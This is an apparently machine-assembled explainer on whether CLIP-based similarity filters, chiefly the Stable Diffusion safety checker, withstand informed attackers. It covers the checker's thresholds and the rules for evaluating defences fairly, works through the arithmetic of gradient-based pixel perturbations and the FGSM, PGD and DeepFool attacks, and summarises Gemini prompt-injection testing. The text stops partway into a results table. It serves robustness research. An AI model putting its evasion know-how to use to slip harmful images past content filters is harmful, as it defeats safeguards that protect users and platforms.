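# Can embedding-similarity harm detectors withstand attackers who know how they work?

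## How a similarity filter decides that something is harmful

A similarity filter screens images or text for harmful content. It turns each input into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to stored lists that represent harmful concepts, and blocks the input if it is too close to any of them. Developers use these filters to check the output of image generators, and data providers use similar ones to clean the image collections on which new models train. The best-documented example is the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Its rule is one line long and public, so attackers can read it. How much protection the filter still offers against them depends on how the numbers are produced.

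### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder produces to represent an image or a text. In the Stable Diffusion checker, an embedding has 768 numbers, none of which has a readable meaning by itself, such as "contains a dog". The information lies in the direction of the whole vector. Embeddings can be pictured as arrows that start from the same point, and a well-trained encoder gives inputs with similar content arrows that point in similar directions.

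Cosine similarity puts a figure on this. To compute it for two vectors u and v, one multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at a right angle score 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions score −1. Most systems first scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the sum of products equal to the cosine similarity, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

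### How CLIP puts pictures and words in one space

A filter that compares pictures with words needs an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings can be compared directly. CLIP is a family of such encoder pairs. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web and introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

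Training proceeds in batches. Take a batch of four images with their four captions. The encoders turn these into eight embeddings, and the training program fills a grid of four rows and four columns with the cosine similarity of every image to every caption. The four entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs, the other twelve to false ones. The program then adjusts both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise relative to the rest. For image i, with sᵢⱼ as its similarity to caption j and T as a scaling constant, the quantity that training pushes down is

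−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / T) ]

and a matching term does the same for each caption across all the images.

This formula depends only on how much higher the true caption's similarity is than the others'. Adding 0.1 to every similarity in the grid does not change the loss. Training therefore does not determine what absolute similarity a true pair should have, but a filter's threshold is set at an absolute similarity.

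Embedding similarities do track content. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions. Its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than earlier measures that relied on reference captions, which CLIP did not use. In one test, each of 32,000 images came with its true caption and a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a good result for an encoder with no training on the task, but CLIP still erred in about one case in eight without an attacker trying to fool it.

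However, the scores are low. Hessel and colleagues found that similarities between images and captions generally ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, and they never saw a negative one. One reason is the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. Even before training, each encoder maps its inputs into a different narrow cone of directions, and training on matched pairs does not close the gap. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and also describes it for SigLIP, a later model of the same type. A photograph of a dog is therefore at a wide angle to the words "a photograph of a dog", though closer to them than to most other text.

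In 768 dimensions, a similarity of 0.20 is less trivial than it looks, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. The cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.036, so 0.20 is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Real embeddings are not random directions, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

### The decision rule

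Write f(x) for the embedding of an input x, c₁, c₂ and so on for the concept vectors (the stored embeddings of the harmful concepts), and τ₁, τ₂ and so on for the thresholds. The filter blocks x if

cos(f(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ for at least one i.

A developer makes a concept vector by running a word or phrase that names the concept through the text encoder once. The filter is zero-shot, meaning that nobody trains the encoder on labelled examples of harmful and harmless images. The same rule applies to text, with the embedding of a user's request replacing that of an image.

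In ordinary zero-shot classification with CLIP, a program compares a picture with several labels and picks the one that scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. A similarity filter has no harmless labels to compare with the harmful ones, and therefore relies on the absolute score. CLIP's training did not constrain that score, so somebody has to choose each threshold by hand.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

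Stable Diffusion's safety filter checks each image after it is generated and before the user sees it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operates from its public code, because the developers had published no documentation. The filter first adjusts the image's pixel values to match CLIP's training images. The image encoder of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, then turns the adjusted image into a vector of 768 numbers. The filter compares this vector with 17 concept vectors, each with its own threshold, and replaces the image with a black one if its similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold.

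The thresholds that Rando and colleagues list run from 0.18 to 0.22. Nine of the 17 concepts have a threshold of 0.19 and five have 0.21. These values fall near the middle of the range Hessel and colleagues reported, although they used a smaller CLIP model and the two scales may not match exactly.

Three further vectors, the "special care" concepts, stand for depictions of children. They never block an image by themselves. A match with any one of them makes the other 17 tests stricter. The arithmetic is easy to follow in Bumblebee, a library for the Elixir programming language that contains a port of the checker and loads the original vectors and thresholds. The code first compares the image with the three special-care vectors, each of which has a threshold of its own. If at least one similarity is above its threshold, the code sets an adjustment a to 0.01, and otherwise to 0. It then computes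 a score for each of the 17 concepts,

scoreᵢ = cos(f(x), cᵢ) − τᵢ + a

and marks the image as unsafe if any score is above 0. (The pseudocode in the appendix of Rando and colleagues has the condition for a the wrong way round; their main text agrees with Bumblebee.)

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20, and is well below the thresholds of the other 16 concepts. If it matches no special-care vector, its score is 0.195 − 0.20, or −0.005, and it passes. If it also has a similarity of 0.21 to a special-care vector whose threshold is 0.20, the checker adds an adjustment of 0.01, which raises the score to +0.005, and blocks the image. The extra precaution for pictures of children is therefore only 0.01 on a scale that in practice spans about 0.4, or a little over half a degree when measured as an angle.

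The developers published the concept vectors but not the words behind them. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, written for the model's documentation page, describes the concepts as "intentionally hidden" to make reverse-engineering less likely. When Rando and colleagues contacted the developers, they gave a different reason, saying they wanted to spare users the explicit vocabulary. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact wording of 15 of the 17 concepts and came close on the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the checker can't block violence or gore. An attacker hardly needs the words, because the checker compares only vectors, and the concept vectors come with the software.

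Many people run Stable Diffusion through a software library called Diffusers. Its pipeline for the later SDXL model leaves out the safety checker, though users can add it themselves, according to the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*.

### Related detectors

Several other detectors start from CLIP embeddings and differ in what happens next. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared five widely used image classifiers, of which the Stable Diffusion checker is the only one with no training stage of its own. (They count 20 concepts for it, because they add the three special-care vectors to the 17.)

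| Detector | Starting point | How it reaches a decision | Images used to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | CLIP | Similarity to fixed concept vectors, with hand-set thresholds | None |
| Q16 | CLIP | Whichever of two learned vectors is closer | 2,941 photographs with moral ratings |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | Five trained linear layers, one for each type of content | 800 AI-generated images |
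| LAION's NSFW detector | CLIP | A small trained network that gives a score from 0 to 1 | Part of the LAION-400M collection |
| NudeNet | Xception, an image network | A network trained as a whole on the task | About 160,000 images with automatic labels |

Q16 is the most closely related detector. Its developers began with the text embeddings of two ordinary sentences, one calling an image positive and one calling it negative. They then adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly until the two embeddings separated the labelled photographs as well as possible. The resulting vectors no longer correspond to any sentence. Q16 still uses cosine similarity, but it compares an image's two scores with each other, so it needs no absolute threshold.

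The *CLIP based NSFW Detector* from LAION, a group that assembles large public collections of images and captions, feeds the CLIP embedding into a small network trained to distinguish explicit images from others. The network can weigh some of the embedding's 768 numbers more heavily than others and combine them in ways that a single cosine cannot. The same detector is still in use as NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data. Like Q16 and the Stable Diffusion checker, it depends entirely on the CLIP embedding. If an attacker can move the embedding, all three detectors work from misleading input, however they process it.

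Fingerprint matching also compares numbers, but it is a different method. An operator computes a short code from each image already known to be illegal, as Microsoft's PhotoDNA does for images of child sexual abuse, and checks new uploads against the stored codes. Each code reflects the appearance of one picture, so it finds copies of that picture, including slightly altered ones. It cannot recognise a new picture of the same kind, such as one made by an image generator.

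### Why developers choose similarity filters

A similarity filter takes little work to build because its developer only has to write down some phrases. The alternative is to collect harmful images and have people look at and label them. Qu and colleagues labelled 12,932 images for their benchmark, doing all the work themselves to avoid exposing anyone else to the material. Even with written definitions, they reached only moderate agreement on which images were unsafe.

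A similarity filter is also fast. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, encoding both the image and the caption. A filter only has to encode the image, because its concept vectors are already stored. After that, the Stable Diffusion checker makes 20 comparisons of 768 multiplications each, a negligible amount of work for a modern processor. If a company already computes embeddings for search or sorting data, the filter adds almost no computation.

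A developer can easily extend a similarity filter to a new concept by encoding a phrase, picking a threshold and adding one vector to the list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* presents building a classifier without retraining as one of CLIP's attractions, but cautions that the choice of class names and thresholds can change the results considerably. The quality of a new concept vector depends on a phrase and a threshold that one person chose, whereas a trained detector has at least learned from examples of what it must separate.

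### Who tries to get past a filter, and what they know

Whether a filter works depends on who is using the system. For a casual user who isn't trying to get around it, the filter catches harmful images that come up by accident, and its accuracy on a collection of ordinary images fairly describes its value.

Another user may know nothing about embeddings and still get past the filter by rephrasing a blocked request and trying again. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops all of 20 attempts is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the user more likely than not gets something through. Real attempts are not independent, and people tend to learn from the ones that fail.

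An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. What the attacker can do depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters (all the numbers inside the encoder) and can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the similarity to any concept vector. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Everyone has white-box access to the Stable Diffusion checker, since its encoder, vectors and thresholds are all public. A company that runs a filter on its own servers can keep these private. But if the filter is built on a public CLIP model, an attacker can prepare the input on a copy of that model, or on a similar one, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model other than the one it was built on.

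Someone who runs an image generator on their own computer can leave the filter out instead of attacking it. Resistance to attack matters when someone else controls the filter, as on a commercial image service or a platform that screens uploads.

Some attackers may want to hide harmful content so that the filter passes an image it should block. Others may want harmless content flagged, for example to have a rival's posts removed or to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. To hide an image from the Stable Diffusion checker, an attacker must bring all 17 similarities down to their thresholds or below, whereas pushing just one above its threshold is enough to get a harmless image blocked. Each added concept vector therefore gives an attacker who is hiding content another condition to meet, and gives one seeking a false alarm another target. Raising the thresholds makes hiding content easier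 and causing false alarms harder.

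## What a fair test against an informed attacker requires

A filter can do well on a large collection of ordinary images and still fail against an attacker, who deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail and needs to find only one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks perfect.

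Researchers learned how to test defences against informed attackers mainly on image classifiers, by re-testing defences that had passed their developers' own tests. Most of those defences were not similarity filters, though two work in much the same way.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and nobody can recall a design once it is in thousands of copies of a product, but a key is easy to change.

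Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot work it out. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

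By these conditions, a similarity filter has little that could serve as a key. A developer can change the thresholds at will, but an attacker can learn something about them from every image the filter blocks or passes. A developer can replace a concept vector by writing one new phrase, but the new vector must point in roughly the same direction to detect the same concept, so an image that evades the old vector will probably evade the new one too. Keeping the encoder secret would help most, but the encoder is often a public CLIP model, and a developer whose private encoder leaked could not quickly train another.

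### Ten detectors, re-tested

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. By 2017, after many failed attempts to build classifiers that resist such inputs, several groups had turned to detecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these detectors, drawn from seven papers, at three levels of knowledge. The attacker was unaware of the detector, knew its type and training method, or had all its parameters.

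All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even against an attacker who used a strong attack but was unaware of the detector. One of these six, a small network that reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of untouched images. An attack designed to evade this detector defeated it completely.

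Another of the ten resembles a similarity filter. It compares the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, in effect an embedding, with the stored outputs for training images of the same class. It flags an image that is too far from them, whereas a similarity filter flags what is too close. Its developers expected late layers to work better than raw pixels because they capture content. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 80% of the altered images scored as more typical of their class than the originals did. The detector did better on handwritten digits, where it forced the attacker to make changes nearly twice as large, enough for people to begin to notice. Using embeddings did not by itself make the detector secure, and its results on an easy dataset did not carry over to a harder one.

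### Obfuscated gradients

Most white-box attacks on images use the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's score. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps fool the model, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack stalls, even though changes just as small as before may still fool the model.

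*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced this effect to three causes. Some defences process the image in abrupt steps or with numerical errors, which leaves no correct gradient to follow. Others add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The rest use a very long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink or grow until it is useless.

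Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. By approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the randomness, the researchers got past six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence resizes and pads each image at random, and its developers had dismissed a more thorough attack as computationally impossible. The classifier's accuracy was 32.8% under their own strongest attack and fell to 0% in the re-test.

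The claims made for the other two defences held up. Both use adversarial training, in which developers train a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. The stronger one still had a robust accuracy of 47%, meaning it classified 47% of attacked inputs correctly. That figure is for a perturbation budget (ε) of 0.031, which let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

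A careless test of a similarity filter could run into the same problem. The filter's verdict is either "blocked" or "passed", and tiny changes to an image almost never alter it, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The cosine similarity behind the verdict changes smoothly, but a tester who used only the verdict's gradient would conclude that the filter was strong even if images were easy to disguise.

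### Adaptive tests that fell short

Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attackers, but many of those tests were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already been through some adaptive evaluation, but better attacks got past all thirteen. The table shows some results from this re-test and the 2018 one, given as robust accuracies unless marked otherwise.

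| Defence | Re-tested by | Budget ε | Developers' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Pixel values encoded in steps, plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Several networks whose outputs form an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
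| Detector that checks how a prediction changes under noise | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.031 | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Blending each image with others | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.031 | About 57% | 44% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, one per class | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

The blending defence added almost nothing in the last two rows. Their apparent partial success came almost entirely from the underlying model, which was adversarially trained and scored 42.5% without any blending.

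One of the thirteen resembles the similarity filter more closely than anything in the 2017 group. Its network turns an image into a vector and assigns the image to the class whose stored vector is nearest. The developers had tested it only with standard attacks, which work on class probabilities and perform badly here because the network's scores are so lopsided. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed their attack at the distances to the stored vectors, robust accuracy fell below 0.5%. That figure does not transfer directly to a harm filter, because the network was not a CLIP model and sorted pictures into ten everyday classes, but comparing images with fixed vectors gave this network no protection of its own.

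The same gap between old and new attacks appears in large commercial models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini language models against instructions hidden in material the model reads for a user, such as an email. The developers trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the developers built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test with calendar entries, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. Training helped more in a test with emails, where the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing only with the old attacks would have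 misled them about how robust the model was.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### The working rules

A developer who claims that a filter is secure must first state what the attacker wants, knows and can do (the threat model). For a similarity filter, that means stating whether the attacker is hiding harmful content or causing false alarms, whether they have the encoder, and how far they may alter the input. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy against white-box attackers who may alter the input by at most 0.031. Testers must then keep to the stated limits, because an attack that exceeds them does not refute the claim.

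A fair test must set the limit on alterations carefully. Small pixel budgets are convenient for research, but someone hiding a harmful picture only needs viewers to be able to see what it shows, and can change much more than 0.031 per pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that small budgets match real threats poorly, but defend using them because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. However, a detector that withstands attacks under a small budget may still fail against larger changes.

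The tester designs the attack after the developer has finalised the defence, and starts again if the developer changes it. Running a standard set of attacks is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, four of which had been tested with AutoAttack, a leading automated tool. On two of those four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while their hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. Non-adaptive attacks are still worth running. Google DeepMind tested eight add-on defences against three attack methods, and the adaptive version did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of 24 cases. The non-adaptive version did better in the other eight, and Shi and colleagues suspect an effect similar to obfuscated gradients.

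An input counts as robust only if it survives every attack tried. Suppose a tester prepares three harmful images and runs two attacks on each:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Survives both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Filter misses it | Filter catches it | No |
| B | Filter catches it | Filter misses it | No |
| C | Filter catches it | Filter catches it | Yes |
| Share caught | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

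Averaged over the two attacks, the filter catches 67% of the images. Reporting only the more successful attack doesn't help, since each attack alone also leaves 67% caught. But an attacker can try both and use whichever works, which gets A and B through, so the filter's robust accuracy is 33%. In symbols, let r(x, a) be 1 if the filter still classifies input x correctly under attack a, and 0 if not. The correct figure is

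meanₓ [ minₐ r(x, a) ]

which takes the worst result for each input before averaging over inputs. It can never be higher than the average over attacks, which is why averages such as those in *UnsafeBench* can make a detector look safer than it is.

The tester also has to report a detector's false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a setting where 1% of harmless inputs trigger an alarm.

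Finally, testers should check whether the attack itself was weak. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- The attack does not always succeed even when there is no limit on changes.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient-based attack found nothing.
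- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each sign points to a search that has gone wrong, since an attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the first attack stopped too early.

A budget of ε = 0.5 makes a good test of the attack, because it lets the attacker turn any image into a plain grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. The error-correcting-code defence in the table reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget on a task with ten classes, and its developers took the shape of their results as evidence that it was sound. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same figure as proof that the attack was broken, and found that unstable arithmetic in the code was spoiling the gradients.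 The same check works for a similarity filter that passes a grey square. Any competent attack should be able to hide every image from it at ε = 0.5, so if the filter still catches some, the attack needs fixing.

### Is the standard too strict for ordinary users?

All this may seem excessive for a filter meant to spare people unrequested explicit images. Shi and colleagues treat how often a battery fails as a matter of safety, and how easily someone can make it fail remotely as a matter of security. A filter for accidental output is a safety device in this sense. Carlini and colleagues accept that when attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, gains in robustness may not justify even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

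The objection shows that not every filter needs a white-box test, but claims about a filter still have to be specific. A claim that a filter "blocks 95% of the explicit images that come up in normal use" needs no adaptive test, because it involves no attacker. A claim that it "stops users from making explicit images" does need one, because some users will try to get around the filter. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The Stable Diffusion checker came with no documentation of which attackers it was meant to stop, or of anything else, so it is hard to say which of its failures contradict what its developers claimed.

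A developer can also make a narrower claim, for instance that a filter on a company's servers withstands people who lack its parameters and can submit only a limited number of images. That claim is legitimate if the limits are realistic. Assuming that the attacker has never heard of the filter is not legitimate, and Carlini and colleagues call success against such an attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner included an unaware attacker in their 2017 tests only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker, and they later regretted not making this clear.

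Ordinary users can also carry out informed attacks, because one skilled person can build an attack and pass it on to people who do not understand how it works. Shi and colleagues focused on attacks that work in many different conversations, because an attacker can build one cheaply and use it against many people. One highly successful attack of this kind against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create.

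### What a failed attack can prove

One successful attack within the stated threat model refutes a claim that no such attack exists. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. One of the ten detectors in the 2017 study switched off parts of the network at random and flagged images whose classification varied too much between runs. The first adaptive attack by Carlini and Wagner did poorly, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They looked into why, found that their method suited this detector badly, and redesigned it. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good detector. (They still rated it the best of the ten, because it forced the attacker to make much larger changes.)

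Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and later attacks can only lower the estimate.

Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness when the testers were competent and tried hard. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after reducing the accuracy of the per-class detectors in the table to 37%. They expected little further progress because the defence was simple and showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, their attack was also simple, and using twice as many steps with ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that the defence's true accuracy under attack is close to 37%, though a better attack could still show that it is lower.

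Only a mathematical proof can set a lower limit on a model's robustness. According to Carlini and colleagues, the available proofs typically show that no change below a certain size will fool the model on a specific set of images. They do not cover other images, including the next one a user submits.

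## Small pixel changes, in theory and in benchmark tests

A similarity score changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker who has the encoder can choose changes that are too small to see but all push the score in the same direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used little more than addition to explain why such changes work so well.

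### Why tiny changes add up

A computer stores a colour image x as a list of n numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Write s(x) for the image's similarity to one concept vector. The gradient g is a list of the same length, and its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the similarity rises as value i rises. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the image, then approximately

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

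Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants to lower the score. The best choice is to subtract ε wherever the gradient is positive and add ε wherever it is negative. Every term in the sum then lowers the score, which falls by

ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

An attacker who wants a false alarm reverses all the signs and raises the score by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sum grows with every pixel, while the limit ε stays the same for an image of any size.

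Random noise of the same size does far less. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, about half the terms raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) is

ε √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The Stable Diffusion checker's encoder accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If all the gradients are assumed, for simplicity, to have the same magnitude, changing each value can move the score by one small unit. Aligned changes move it by 150,528 units in total. Random changes partly cancel out, like heads and tails in 150,528 coin tosses, and typically move it by about √150,528, or 388, units. The aligned change is therefore about 388 times as powerful as the random one, although both change each pixel by the same amount.

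Suppose the filter gives a harmful image a similarity of 0.25 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20, so the attacker has to lower the score by 0.05. With ε = 0.01, this is possible if the average gradient magnitude is at least 0.05 / (0.01 × 150,528), or about 0.000033. At that minimum, random noise would typically move the score by only 0.00013, so no realistic number of random attempts would get the image through.

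In practice, the gradient is larger for some pixel values than for others. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, calculated how much this matters. If the gradient points in a random direction, the advantage over coin-toss noise is about 0.8 times the square root of n, or roughly 310 for this image. If the score depended on a single pixel value, there would be no advantage, because there would be no small effects to add up. An encoder that uses the whole picture is much closer to the first case.

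The cosine does not dampen these changes. It varies slowly when two vectors are nearly parallel and fastest when they are at a right angle, because its rate of change is the sine of the angle between them. At a threshold of 0.20, or about 78 degrees, the sine is 0.98, almost its maximum, so turning an embedding by about 3 degrees is enough to lower a similarity from 0.25 to 0.20.

### How well the argument fits real networks

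The argument assumes that the score is a linear function of the pixels, but encoders are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for any classifier whose decision boundary is nearly flat. The boundary is the set of images where the verdict is about to change, which for a similarity filter with one concept means the images that score exactly at the threshold. They measured a change by its overall length instead of its largest value, and found that random noise must be about √n times as large as the best-chosen change to alter the verdict. That factor is about 400 for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. In their example, the random noise needed to make one network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke is plainly visible, while the best-chosen change is not.

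The same theory predicts that networks should tolerate some severe distortions. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels adds errors that behave much like random noise. Franceschi and colleagues reduced the number of levels in 8,000 ImageNet photographs from the usual 256 and found that the network VGG-19 still gave most of them the same label at about 3 bits, or eight levels. Because a network can keep its label for a visibly degraded image but change it for one that looks unaltered, tests with noise or compression can't replace tests with deliberate attacks.

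An attacker does not need full control over the pixels either. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can only combine m random patterns to change an image with n values. The smallest successful change is then about √(n/m) times as large as it would be with full control. With one pattern for every hundred values, the factor is only about 10. In tests on four classifiers with 1,000 images each, the average results were within 10% of this prediction. A defence that leaves the attacker only 1% of the directions of change may therefore help less than its developer expects.

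### Where the linear estimate stops holding

The factor of 388 is the ratio of an aligned change's effect to a random one's, so it does not give the size of either effect. A budget of 0.01 can get past a particular filter only if the encoder's gradients are large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that a deep network can in principle give nearly constant output around each training image and still distinguish one image from another. Ordinary training does not require this, and CLIP's training contains no penalty for steep gradients, so the vulnerability comes from how people train encoders and is not a mathematical property of embeddings.

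The gradient also changes as the image changes. A straight-line estimate extended far enough can predict impossible values, such as a cosine above 1 or a pixel darker than black. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the changes that fooled their networks matched the starting gradient less and less as the budget grew, and some pointed against it. A single image also had many separate successful changes, spread widely through the permitted range and roughly at right angles to one another, so learning to recognise one would help a defender little.

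Sharp corners in the boundary also cause a problem for the estimate. Fawzi and colleagues saw boundaries that were almost flat between two classes but bent abruptly where two boundaries met. The Stable Diffusion checker's boundary has many such corners because the checker has 17 concepts. A change that brings the highest similarity below its threshold may leave another similarity above its own threshold. The attacker then has to recalculate and continue from the new position, so applying the formula once is not enough.

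### Three attack methods

Researchers mostly use three methods to find harmful changes when they have the model's parameters. The methods differ mainly in how much they rely on the linear estimate.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the formula once. It calculates the gradient at the original image and moves every value by the full ε in the damaging direction. For a truly linear model, no change within the budget does more damage. FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was 0.25, which is large, but people can still read the digits easily.

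Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves any value outside the budget back to its limit. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset and found similar levels of damage, with no outliers that did much more. They concluded that other attacks that use only gradients were unlikely to do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, from 2025, still calls it the standard benchmark attack.

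DeepFool looks for the smallest pixel change that alters the classifier's label. It treats the decision boundary as flat, moves the image to where that boundary should be, and repeats this until the label changes. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it stops at the first label change, so it does not use any remaining allowed change to make the error more secure. *DeepFool* (2015) acknowledges that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change, but reports that the changes it finds are very small in practice.

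CLIP has little resistance to PGD. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, used a CLIP model to classify images from 16 collections, ranging from pets and food to satellite photographs. It averaged 61.51% accuracy on unaltered images. Ten steps of PGD reduced this to 2.70% with a budget of 1/255, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.09%. Random noise of up to 4/255 left the average at 61.61%, although changes on individual collections ranged from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

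These figures come from ordinary zero-shot classification, where a tiny shift can change the predicted label if two labels have nearly equal scores. An obviously explicit image might score well above a similarity filter's threshold, so evading the filter could take a larger shift. The CLIP results make it likely that such filters are fragile, but testing one requires attacking it directly.

### The UnsafeBench attacks

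Qu and colleagues ran that test on the Stable Diffusion checker and several alternatives. The UnsafeBench collection has 10,146 labelled images, of which 4,048 are unsafe. About half come from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The benchmark compares eight detectors: the five image classifiers described earlier and three vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. The attacks covered seven of the eight, leaving out OpenAI's GPT-4V, a vision-language model, because its gradients are not public.

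For each detector and each source of images, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that the detector had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They then altered the images with random Gaussian noise (numbers drawn from a bell curve), FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The budget was 0.01 per value, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, and PGD and DeepFool could take up to 100 steps. Every detector starts at 100% by design, so the robust accuracies below leave out mistakes it already makes on unaltered images. These are the results for real-world images:

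| Detector | Noise | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | Reported average |
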